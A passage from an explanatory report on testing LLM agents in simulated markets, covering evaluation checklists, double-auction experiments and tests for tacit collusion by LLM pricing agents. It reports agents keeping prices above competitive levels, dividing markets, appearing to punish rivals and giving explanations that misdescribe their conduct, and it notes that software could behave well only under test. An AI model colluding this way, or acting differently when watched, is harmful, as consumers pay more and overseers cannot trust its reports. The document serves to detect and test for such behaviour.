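The comparison measured the effect of the rules together with the effect of a better way of ordering. Without the rules, the seller offered a single package at one price, which the buyer could accept or reject. With the rules, the seller listed a basic package and separate extras, and a program picked the best combination for the buyer. When Zhu and Chang gave every condition the same offer format and buyer program, the three effects became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8. Only the negative effect was clearly different from zero, and each buyer profile still had just one conversation per condition.

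Next they took the four buyer profiles with the largest gains under the 14-billion-parameter model, averaging +229, and ran each condition three more times. The new effects were +83.7, −68.3, 0 and +135, averaging +37.6. Some shrinkage was likely, because the largest of 30 noisy results are usually large partly by luck. But the noise was large even though the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, was only 0.2. About half of the variation in the repeated results came from rerunning the same conversation. With four profiles, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 181 or more, nearly five times the average it found.

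Testing a rule that restrains greedy sellers requires greedy sellers, so Zhu and Chang also varied the seller's instructions. A seller told to emphasise compliance earned 25.8 on average, and an ordinary "self-interested" seller earned 57.5. A seller under strong pressure to make profits asked roughly five times as many prying questions as the ordinary one but earned only 33.8. This test covered three buyer profiles with two conversations each, so the ranking of the three sellers could be due to chance. Even so, nobody had shown that the sellers were maximising profit.

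Finally, they replaced the language model with two *scripted controls*, fixed programs whose known behaviour can be used to test whether a measure detects what it should. The first searched for the most profitable offer. It took the buyer's entire gain but always chose an efficient package, so total surplus was already at the first best and the rules could only lower it. The second forced buyers to take up to two extras that cost more than they were worth.

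These are the two sellers from the previous section. The rules pushed both programs into the same final deals, so buyers gained 44.0 with either one. The profit-maximiser lost 68.5, so total surplus fell by 24.5. The bundler lost 25.3, so total surplus rose by 18.7. The scoring method can therefore detect a benefit when there is one, but whether the rules create value depends on which kind of seller the market contains.

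From these experiments Zhu and Chang drew up four checks that a study should pass before it claims that a market rule works:

| Check | What it requires | Result for the hotel market |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive validity | Agents respond to their stated goal in the expected direction | Inconclusive |
| Protocol isolation | Conditions differ only in the rule under test | Invalid at first, passed after the correction |
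| Stochastic stability | The effect is larger than the variation between repeated runs | Inconclusive |
| Accounting completeness | Completed trades, buyer surplus, seller profit and total surplus appear together | Passed |

*Invalid* means that a known flaw in the design prevents the study from supporting the claim, and more data from the same design won't help. *Inconclusive* means that the question is sound but there is too little evidence to answer it. Neither verdict means "no effect", so the hotel study doesn't show whether the rules work.

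The study is limited by its models, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models may well pass the incentive check. In the full set of 60 buyer profiles, 43 had outside options with negative value, so those buyers would accept almost any offer. Sellers also had only two rounds of questions, which gave them little opportunity to extract the information that the first rule protects.

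The incentive check can mislead when a seller already earns the maximum profit and so can't earn more under pressure. As an alternative, Zhu and Chang suggest comparing the agent's profit with that of a scripted profit-maximiser, which avoids this problem.

### Do language models behave like traders?

A simulation could pass all four checks and still contain agents that trade badly. The usual standard for competent trading comes from Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). In the first of his classroom experiments, each buyer received a card with the most they could pay for one unit, and each seller a card with the least they could accept. These limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, and supply met demand at $2.00, but participants saw only their own cards. They called out offers until trading stopped, and then the market reopened with the same cards.

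Smith tracked the *coefficient of convergence*,

α = 100 × σ / *P*,

where *P* is the equilibrium price and σ is the standard deviation of actual prices around it. A value of zero means that every trade took place at the equilibrium price. Over five periods, α fell from 11.8 to 3.5, and the average price went from $1.80 to $2.03. It tended to fall in all but one of his other tests too.

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and concluded that the model could not reach equilibrium. Their values of α were 4.17, 20.00, 11.33, 11.83 and 2.67. But the last value is lower than Smith's, and they report only one series of five rounds, too few to show whether prices were converging or fluctuating without a trend.

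*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) ran the market ten times with each of three newer models. The table gives efficiency as a share of the first best, and each pair of figures covers the first and fifth rounds.

| Traders | Trades | α | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 5 → 6 | 11.8 → 3.5 | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 79% → 91% |
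| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 47% → 67% |

Only the smallest model improved steadily, as people did. Theory predicts six trades, but the sixth adds no surplus because the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both $2.00, so five well-matched trades capture the full $7.50. GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than four trades in every round and missed a good part of that surplus.

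Agents missed trades mostly because they haggled for too long. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent, and GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited to trade until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Each round allowed 300 turns, which often ran out before agents reached a deal. Struski and colleagues concede that longer rounds might produce more trades, but they count slow convergence as a failure in itself. The instructions told agents to maximise profit but not how to weigh a better price against the risk of no deal, so another prompt might change the result.

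Buyers and sellers also behaved differently, even though the market was symmetrical. Among GPT-5.4 mini agents, sellers posted roughly three times as many orders as buyers for about the same number of trades, so their *fill rate*, the share of orders that lead to a trade, was much lower. Over 90 percent of the sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, whereas nearly 40 percent of the buyers' exceeded 25 cents.

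The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because it sets averages over ten runs against a single classroom session and has no efficiency figure for the human traders. Struski and colleagues also did not report results for a random trader under the same 300-turn limit, which would show how much of the loss came from the agents and how much from the limit.

Still, the results complicate tests for collusion. The average price among GPT-5.4 mini agents was $2.13 in the last round. If agents can settle above the competitive price without colluding, a high price alone isn't proof of collusion.

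Language models can trade efficiently when the rules do most of the matching. Three of Chupilkin's four models exceeded 90 percent efficiency in the call market. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 did too in Erdogan and colleagues' sealed auction, when the models knew only how the others ranked. Language models are less dependable when they have to decide when to stop haggling.

### Why a result may not hold elsewhere

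Small changes in wording can have large effects. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They described the same strategic, payoff-seeking character either in plain prose or as a descriptive list. Over 30 runs with each version, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the prose and 23.0 percent with the list. Changing the format shifted cooperation by at most 7.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, but by up to 77.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

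Against scripted opponents, the same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27.1 points on average. An evaluator who used only scripted opponents would therefore have underestimated the problem.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), argues that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. Exploring an idea requires little, explaining why something happens requires more, and recommending a policy requires the most. A test used to decide whether an agent may enter a real market should be checked as thoroughly as a policy recommendation.

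Markets made up of copies of one model can look more stable than real ones. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had six agents forecast the price of an asset, and the forecasts determined the price. The asset's fundamental value, based on its dividends, was 60, and they counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. They then chose two models that always formed bubbles among their own copies and four that never did. When one agent of each model traded in the same market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs with the same setup. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which had priced the asset at or near 60 among their own copies, began chasing the trend when each traded with five bubble-prone agents.

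Results like these also show why a few runs can mislead. If a bubble forms half the time, three runs will all have the same outcome one time in four. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran three mixed markets with older models. Prices stayed close to the fundamental value in two and formed a noticeable bubble in the third. Rerunning one buyer profile doesn't add buyers to the sample either. Zhu and Chang average the repeated conversations for each profile before comparing conditions, because counting each conversation as a separate buyer would make the result look more certain than it is.

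Simulated people may not behave like real ones. Henning and colleagues compared markets of 20 identical agents with 19 human markets. The average squared gap between the price and the fundamental value was about 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 430 for the average human market price. Saxena and colleagues found that some other models formed bubbles resembling human ones, so an evaluator can't assume that simulated traders will produce smaller bubbles than people do.

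A model built from LLM agents can closely match human behaviour in total while its individual agents behave differently from individual people, according to *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which warns against using such a model to explain behaviour or design interventions. In a test for extraction, a sales agent that fails to mislead AI buyers may therefore still mislead people, or vice versa. Agents may also notice that they are in a simulation and change their behaviour.

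### Checklist

Before relying on a test market, an evaluator should be able to tick off the following:

- **Claim.** Write down what the test should establish and about which market. Use several trading rules if the claim is general.
- **Values.** Calculate the first best in advance, and give some buyers outside options good enough to make them walk away.
- **Information.** Record what each agent knows about the others, and keep it the same in every condition unless it is the thing under test.
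- **Scripted controls.** Put a random trader, a profit-maximiser and a program that destroys value in a known way through the same market and the same scoring.
- **Incentives.** Check that agents understand the rules and that changing their goal changes their behaviour.
- **Isolation.** Hold the offer format, the software that reads replies and the buyer's decision method fixed across conditions.
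- **Wording.** Rewrite the instructions in at least two other ways without changing their meaning, and do so with AI agents on both sides.
- **Population.** Test mixtures of models as well as copies of one.
- **Horizon.** Run the market until prices settle, or report that they were still moving.
- **Runs.** Choose the buyer profiles before seeing any results, and use a pilot to work out how many profiles and repetitions the test needs.
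- **Logs.** Keep prompts, raw replies, extracted actions and random seeds, and count the unreadable replies.
- **People.** Compare the agents with human participants if the claim is about harm to humans.
- **Verdict.** Decide in advance which failures will make the result Invalid and which will make it Inconclusive.

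## Testing pricing agents for collusion

Sellers that fix prices by email, as some of the vending-machine agents did, leave a written record. But agents can also keep prices high without any messages or explicit agreement, by watching each other's prices and not undercutting them. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, and they call prices above the competitive benchmark *supracompetitive*. A high price alone doesn't prove collusion, so a test has to measure how high prices are and then find out what keeps them there.

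### The standard market

Most of the experiments use a market that *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied with simple learning programs. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) adapted it for language models. In each of hundreds of periods, two sellers set prices at the same time, then see both prices and their own sales and profit. They can't communicate and aren't told how demand works.

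Demand follows a *logit* formula, which divides customers between the sellers and the option of buying nothing, according to how attractive each choice is. With 100 potential customers per period, seller 1 sells

*q*₁ = 100 × *e*₁ / (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + 1),

where a seller charging *p* has attractiveness *e* = exp((2 − *p*) / 0.25). The 2 stands for the product's quality and the 1 for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 sets how loyal customers are: the smaller it is, the more sales a seller loses by charging a few cents more than its rival. Each unit costs $1 to supply.

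Because the evaluator chose the formula, they can calculate two benchmarks before running any agent. To find the competitive price, the evaluator starts with any pair of prices and calculates each seller's best reply to the other's price in turn, until neither seller would change its price. The competitive price is $1.47, at which each seller earns $22.29 per period. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit, is $1.92, at which each earns $33.75 per period.

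The *profit-gain index* places the observed profit between these benchmarks:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the market with two copies of GPT-5.2, and the sellers earned $27.19 each on average over the last 50 of 300 periods. The index is (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 4.90 / 11.46, or about 0.43, which means the agents captured about 43 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make.

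The index measures only the sellers' gains. When prices rise from the competitive to the monopoly level, the two sellers together gain $22.9 per period and customers lose $38.8. The difference, $15.9, is deadweight loss.

Profit also falls once prices pass the monopoly level, so a low profit index can mean either fierce competition or prices far above that level. Evaluators should therefore calculate the same index for prices. GPT-5.2's average price was $1.79, a price index of about 0.71. If both sellers had charged exactly $1.79 throughout, they would have earned about $32.5 each, for a profit index of 0.89 instead of the actual 0.43. Prices must have varied a good deal between runs, sellers or periods, so evaluators should plot every run before trusting the averages.

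### Forcing a price cut

Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price. If one cuts its price to about $1.66 for a period while the other keeps its price unchanged, the first earns $41.2 instead of $33.75, and its rival's profit drops to $20.0. Either seller could gain $7.4 this way in any period. The prospect of retaliation deters sellers in a colluding pair from doing so, while sellers in a pair that optimises badly haven't found the better price. Both pairs would score 1 on the index.

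To tell them apart, the evaluator lets prices settle and saves the complete state of the market, including the agents' notes to themselves. The evaluator then runs two copies from the saved state, leaving one undisturbed as a baseline because prices set by language models fluctuate even without intervention. In the other copy, the evaluator overrides one agent's price with a cut for a single period and then returns control to the agent.

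If the rival retaliates and both prices later climb back, the pair meets the classic test for collusion. Three periods at the competitive price would cost the agent that cut its price 3 × 11.46 = $34.4, far more than the $7.4 it gained. If the rival ignores the cut, the agent keeps the $7.4, and the high price did not depend on a threat of retaliation. A permanent fall in both prices is harder to interpret. Agents following the simplest collusive strategy in theory punish a cut forever, but the same pattern would appear if the two agents had kept prices high only because they had not yet learned that undercutting was profitable.

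Evaluators should test price cuts of several sizes, since a sensible seller might ignore a one-cent cut but respond to a twenty-cent one. A history that contradicts an agent's own notes may also confuse it, so the test is worth repeating with a scripted seller that makes the cut and then returns to the old price.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measure only outcomes and argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them. They are right about the harm, but knowing why prices are high helps to predict what happens when a new seller undercuts them. Prices that are high because of inertia may collapse, whereas agents that retaliate may drive the new seller to raise its price.

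### Q-learning and the case of the slow learner

Calvano and colleagues used *Q-learning* programs, which start with no knowledge of markets. Each program keeps a table of how much long-run profit it expects from each price, given the two prices charged in the previous period. After every period it revises one entry. In the version that Keppo and colleagues reproduce,

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period).

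The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often over time. Keppo and colleagues follow Calvano and colleagues in treating the program as fully trained once its preferred price in every situation has not changed for 100,000 periods.

Pairs of pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that they also learned to punish price cuts and then return to the high price. Fish and colleagues report that the punishments faded over several periods. Nobody had programmed the strategy or given the programs a way to communicate.

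The main objection is that slow or faulty learning can produce the same high prices. Lee recounts that later researchers got seemingly collusive results from programs that stopped experimenting before they discovered that undercutting was profitable. The prices a program settles on also depend on whether it learns from the profits it would have made at other prices.

Bichler and colleagues studied a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Pairs of standard learning programs that saw only their own results took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to reach competitive prices, so an evaluator who stopped after 10,000 would have found many of them charging too much. One method favours options it has tried too little to rule out. When two copies of it competed, prices were still near the ceiling after 10 million periods.

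Language models are already trained and usually settle on a price within a few hundred periods, but they can optimise badly too. Fish and colleagues first ran five models as the only seller in a market, where a wrong price can't be the result of collusion. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, while the other four models never found it.

### Harmless-looking words

Fish and colleagues then gave pairs of GPT-4 agents one of two prompts and did 21 runs of 300 periods with each. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent should avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned cooperating with the other seller.

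Prices were supracompetitive under both prompts. Under the undercutting prompt, prices averaged $1.69 and profit was $28.6 per seller, an index of 0.55. Under the profitability prompt, prices were significantly higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were close to the monopoly maximum. The reminder about sales added no new information, since agents with either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether pricing below a competitor would sell more.

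When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different prompts, the agent with the profitability prompt charged more and earned less than its rival.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt. The profitability prompt still led to higher prices, and 76 percent of its runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent passed the monopoly price. Under the undercutting prompt, the average price fell below the competitive price. The effect went in the same direction as before but differed in size, so evaluators can't assume that a given phrase will affect prices by the same amount in another model.

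To test whether these agents were colluding in the strict sense, Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price followed its rival's in ordinary play, without forcing a price cut. Under the profitability prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 1 cent after its rival cut by 10 cents, and the effect faded over the next few periods. Under the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. They read this as reward and punishment, but the punishment is mild. In the example above, a response of that size would cost the cutter roughly $2.6 in later profit, against the $7.4 it gained. An average can hide occasional fierce retaliation, however, which is another reason to force a price cut.

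Their other evidence is stronger. They went back to early periods of the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Across 3,024 such choices, prices were about 4 cents higher than in the original runs. Sentences about undercutting rivals lowered prices by about as much. Worry about price wars seems to raise these agents' prices, whether or not their rivals would have started one.

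### Dividing the market

Sellers can also collude by *market division*, in which each leaves some products or customers to the other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* with two firms that sell two products and choose quantities instead of prices. Each product sells for 100 minus half the total quantity on the market. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the product that is cheaper to make is different for each firm. The firms can't communicate, and the agents don't know that the game lasts 50 rounds.

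Without coordination, each firm should make about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of its higher-cost one, at a price of about 63. In the example run, GPT-4.1 ran both firms, and each ended up as the only seller of one product. Consumer surplus fell to about 73 percent of its competitive level, which implies a price near 69, just below the monopoly price of 70.

Dividing the market hardly reduces total surplus, because the cheaper producer of each product now makes all of it. Per product and round, consumers lose about 368 and the firms gain about 352. The division is almost a pure transfer from consumers to firms, so an evaluator who measured only efficiency would miss it.

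When costs differ, some specialisation is sensible without collusion, so runs with equal costs are a better test. In Lin and colleagues' equal-cost runs, where both products cost 50, GPT-4.1 still divided the market significantly more than the competitive benchmark predicts, over five runs at each of three temperature settings. They tested six models and found that many could divide the markets but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

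In the example run, neither firm went back to the product it had given up. At those prices, making about 19 units of it would have earned an extra 176 in the first round, roughly a tenth of the firm's profit. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood the other firm would retaliate. They may be right, but their prompt also told agents that producing "even none" of a product could be justified, and an agent may simply stop thinking about a product it has dropped. One Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent considered returning to a product it had left. The evaluator could find out which explanation is right by forcing a firm back into the abandoned product for one round, just as one forces a price cut.

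In these runs, both firms used the same model. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested models from different providers in the same market, and according to Lee, mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs using the same model.

### Patience, information and numbers

Theory predicts which differences between sellers should matter. Let the *discount factor* be the value today of a dollar of profit next period, so that 0.95 describes a patient seller and 0 one that cares only about the present. If a cut brings permanent competition, Keppo and colleagues show that collusion can last only if both sellers' discount factors are at least

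(profit from cutting − collusive profit) / (profit from cutting − competitive profit).

For the monopoly price in the standard market, the threshold with the most profitable price cut is (41.2 − 33.75) / (41.2 − 22.29), or about 0.39. If the rival notices only one cut in four, cheating becomes safer and the threshold rises to about 0.72.

This test used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, with the discount factor written into the prompt. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods. Two patient agents settled at $1.80, 22 percent above the competitive price. One patient and one impatient agent settled 10 percent above it, and two impatient agents settled at the competitive price. When one of two patient agents couldn't see the other's past prices, they settled 7 percent above the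 competitive price.

Replacing one agent with a 14-billion-parameter version barely changed prices, which were 21 percent above the competitive level. Replacing it with a trained Q-learning program instead left prices only 2 to 8 percent above that level, and they never settled.

Fish and colleagues had found no such effect of patience. They told GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, and over 12 runs the average price stayed at $1.69. That instruction was vague, so a test of patience should use explicit discount factors, including zero.

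Keppo and colleagues also added sellers, and concluded that collusion weakens with four sellers and fails with five. But they measured every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding sellers increases competition, so the benchmark should fall. The table shows the benchmark recalculated from the demand formula. The last column assumes that all sellers charged the average price.

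| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Reported rise | Corrected rise | Approximate profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

With three sellers, the price was almost exactly the monopoly price. With five, prices never settled, and the figure given is the average of the lowest prices in the final period, which is still well above the competitive level. Adding sellers helps keep prices down once there are at least four, but less than the original percentages suggest.

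In a check with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, two patient agents charged $2.31, 57 percent above the competitive price. When a patient agent was paired with an impatient one, the price fell to $2.00, or 36 percent above. Both prices exceed the monopoly price, which is only 31 percent above the competitive one. Sellers who both charge $2.31 earn about $23.9 each, an index of 0.14, and at $2.00 they earn about $33.3, an index of 0.96. The mixed pair therefore probably colluded more successfully, although Keppo and colleagues take the price drop as confirmation that differences weaken collusion.

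### Who raises the price and who profits

Lee put four sellers in the standard market, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with reasoning set to the minimum. Lee ran each of eleven combinations 20 times for 200 periods and measured results over the last 50. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. The table shows eight of the combinations. A market counts as settled if its prices had almost stopped changing.

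| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
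| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Prices in the GPT-5 nano market drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, and total surplus ended up much lower than under a perfect cartel. Judged on profit alone, this market looks the most competitive of all. Gemini had a milder version of the same problem. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly $3.00, and in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there, leaving each seller with less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, so their explanations were not useful evidence of what they were doing.

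Mixing models had no consistent effect on collusion. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at prices above the average of their single-model versions, because Gemini started high and soon stopped cutting its prices. Markets with Claude but not Gemini tended to settle below theirs. None of these differences stayed significant in Lee's main test after correction for seven comparisons, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The effect on stability was much clearer. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT-5 nano settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

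The agent that raised the price gained less than the one that undercut it. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, Gemini charged $1.85 and DeepSeek $1.79, and the six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. DeepSeek also earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT-5 nano. Economists have long known this pattern in human markets as *price leadership*, in which followers sell more by pricing just below the leader. An evaluator who uses profit to identify the agent that raised the price will pick a follower, and one who tests the follower only against copies of itself may never see the behaviour.

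The agents showed little sign of punishing rivals that undercut them. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time. Claude agents did so 18 percent of the time. Yet a seller that cut to $1.50 while the other three held the monopoly price would raise its profit by about 70 percent. Inertia explains the high prices at least as well as fear of retaliation does. However, some of the undercuts were as small as a cent, and Lee did not force a larger one.

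### The same model in a different set-up

A firm that deploys a pricing agent also decides what information the agent gets and how often it acts. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in their market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In the first, the model set a price every period after reading the full price history, including its rival's prices. In the second, it read a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 periods and gave a probability for each possible price, and a program drew prices using those probabilities. Consumers kept 15 percent of the surplus with the first set-up, over 5 runs of 300 periods, and 95 percent with the second, over sets of 10 runs of 2,000 periods.

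To find out which change mattered, they returned to logit demand and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each. Asking for probabilities left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each roughly halved the price index. All the changes together reduced it to 0.13.

Hiding rivals' prices from an agent does not guarantee competitive pricing. In a single run with Gemini 3 Flash, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices faced one that could. The better-informed agent kept returning to high prices, and the less-informed agent inferred from its own sales that it could charge more too. Over the last 100 periods, the less-informed agent took 71 percent of the profit, while prices stayed far above the competitive level.

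### Before calling an agent collusive or safe

A full test could go as follows.

1. Run the agent as the only seller, and then against a scripted rival with a fixed price. An agent that can't find the best price in either case will give results that are hard to interpret in a larger market.
2. Run two copies with the prompt, memory and data that the firm intends to use. Continue until prices settle, or for at least 300 periods, and report the profit and price indices for each run.
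3. Change the model mix. Include at least two other model families, a simple learning program and a scripted seller that always undercuts, and report each seller's profit separately.
4. Change the number of sellers from two to five, and recalculate both benchmarks each time.
5. Reword the prompt, once to stress protecting profit and once to stress winning sales.
6. Change the memory and information: full or summarised history, visible or hidden rival prices, frequent or occasional decisions.
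7. Set the discount factor to 0, to 0.95 and to something in between.
8. Combine the settings that gave the highest prices, since the effect of one can depend on another.
9. Force price cuts of several sizes wherever the profit or price index exceeds a limit chosen in advance.

The number of runs matters most when a test finds no collusion. Even 20 runs without collusion are compatible with a true collusion rate of up to 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

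| Prices and profits | After a forced cut | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both well above competitive | Retaliation, then recovery | Tacit collusion |
| Both well above competitive | No response | Supracompetitive prices without a threat behind them |
| Prices above monopoly, profits low | Any | Failure to optimise, which still harms buyers |
| Both near competitive in every variation | Not needed | No collusion found under the conditions tested |

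An agent that reaches the bottom row has been cleared only for the conditions tested, not as safe in general. If the firm or a competitor later changes its prompt, model or data feed, someone has to run the test again.

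## Detecting collusion in pricing systems already in use

Laboratory tests for collusion depend on rerunning the market with a different prompt, a different rival or a forced price cut. A competition authority investigating real shops cannot do this. It sees prices, sometimes costs and sales, and perhaps some code or logs if a court orders the firm to release them. It cannot observe what the same shops would have charged without the software.

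The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed that authorities inspect the code of pricing algorithms for forbidden rules, or run the algorithms on invented market data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives reasons to doubt both methods. The code of a neural network reveals little about how it will behave, and a pricing system has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. A firm could also write software that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its emissions controls. If a pricing system uses a language model, investigators should ask for its prompt first, because prompts are readable and a phrase about protecting profitability raised prices in the laboratory.

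The other methods need different data and establish different things.

| Method | Data needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Prices, costs and adoption dates, for users and non-users | Whether the software raised margins |
| Statistical screen | Prices, and preferably costs | Which markets deserve a closer look |
| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a range for its costs | Whether that seller was competing |
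| Reading the agent's reasoning | Reasoning logs | What the agent gave as its reasons |

### Petrol stations before and after the software

Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, which gives researchers an unusually complete record. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this record in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study AI pricing software that became widely available to stations in 2017. They had to infer which stations had bought the software. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in a summary with the same title.

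The researchers tracked four measures of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil and to local weather. They found the week when each measure changed most sharply, and counted a station as an adopter of the software if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

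Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect business to improve. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but shouldn't affect its margin in any other way. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that headquarters help pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent. On a hypothetical margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be 1.2 cents.

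Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins at adopting stations with no local competitor. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, those stations should have benefited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put the increase in those markets at almost 40 percent, compared with markets where no station had adopted it. This pattern is hard to explain unless the software weakened competition.

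Where all the stations had adopted, a station also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. That looks like punishment, though a policy of matching every lower price would produce the same pattern. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

The study has two weak points. If headquarters changed something else when it introduced the software, such as how it set wholesale prices, the instrument would not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the software. The data also don't show whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Stations that share a supplier might coordinate through it, while stations with separate software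 would have to coordinate by watching each other, and the law treats these cases very differently. Clark and Ershov sensibly recommend that authorities take a census of which firms use which software.

### Screening prices for suspicious patterns

If every seller adopted its pricing system long ago, or nobody can date the change, an authority can't compare the market before and after adoption. It can instead use *screens*, inexpensive statistical checks that pick out markets to investigate.

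The simplest screen compares prices with costs, or with prices in similar markets. It produces many false alarms, because margins can be high when sellers are few or stock is scarce. Language-model traders can also settle on prices above the competitive level without colluding, as happened in the classroom-market experiments.

Another screen flags prices that move too little. Human cartels often leave their price alone when costs change, because members would have to agree on each new price. If wholesale costs swing between $50 and $60 and every shop stays at $80, the pricing warrants investigation. This screen is less reliable for software, since programs can stay coordinated through many small price changes a day. A rigid price can also result from incompetence, as it did with the Gemini agents that never moved from their opening price.

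Response patterns contain more information, but they too can have innocent explanations. Hartline and colleagues point out that hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because they all know when demand is high. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that retailers with faster pricing technology respond quickly when slower rivals change their prices. In their model, one seller with better technology can be enough to raise everyone's prices, because slower sellers gain little from a price cut that a rival can match within the hour. If all the sellers in the model have fast software, prices can reach collusive levels without the usual collusive strategies. Fast matching is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether a seller intends to punish rivals for cutting prices.

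If collusion is rare, even a good screen will mostly flag competitive markets. Suppose 20 of 1,000 local markets are collusive, and a screen catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It will flag 16 collusive markets and 49 competitive ones, so about three out of four investigations will find no collusion.

### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline and colleagues propose a test that needs data from only one seller. A competing seller should charge the price that earns it the most, given what its rivals charge. If its records show that it could have consistently earned more by charging differently, it has *regret*, measured by the profit it missed.

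Their example has two sellers with different products (the prices here are theirs multiplied by 100). Each buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The buyer takes the product that leaves the larger surplus, or buys nothing. Seller 1's cost is $10 and Seller 2's is $20, which makes the competitive prices about $50 and $55. Suppose the sellers collude and charge $60 and $66 instead.

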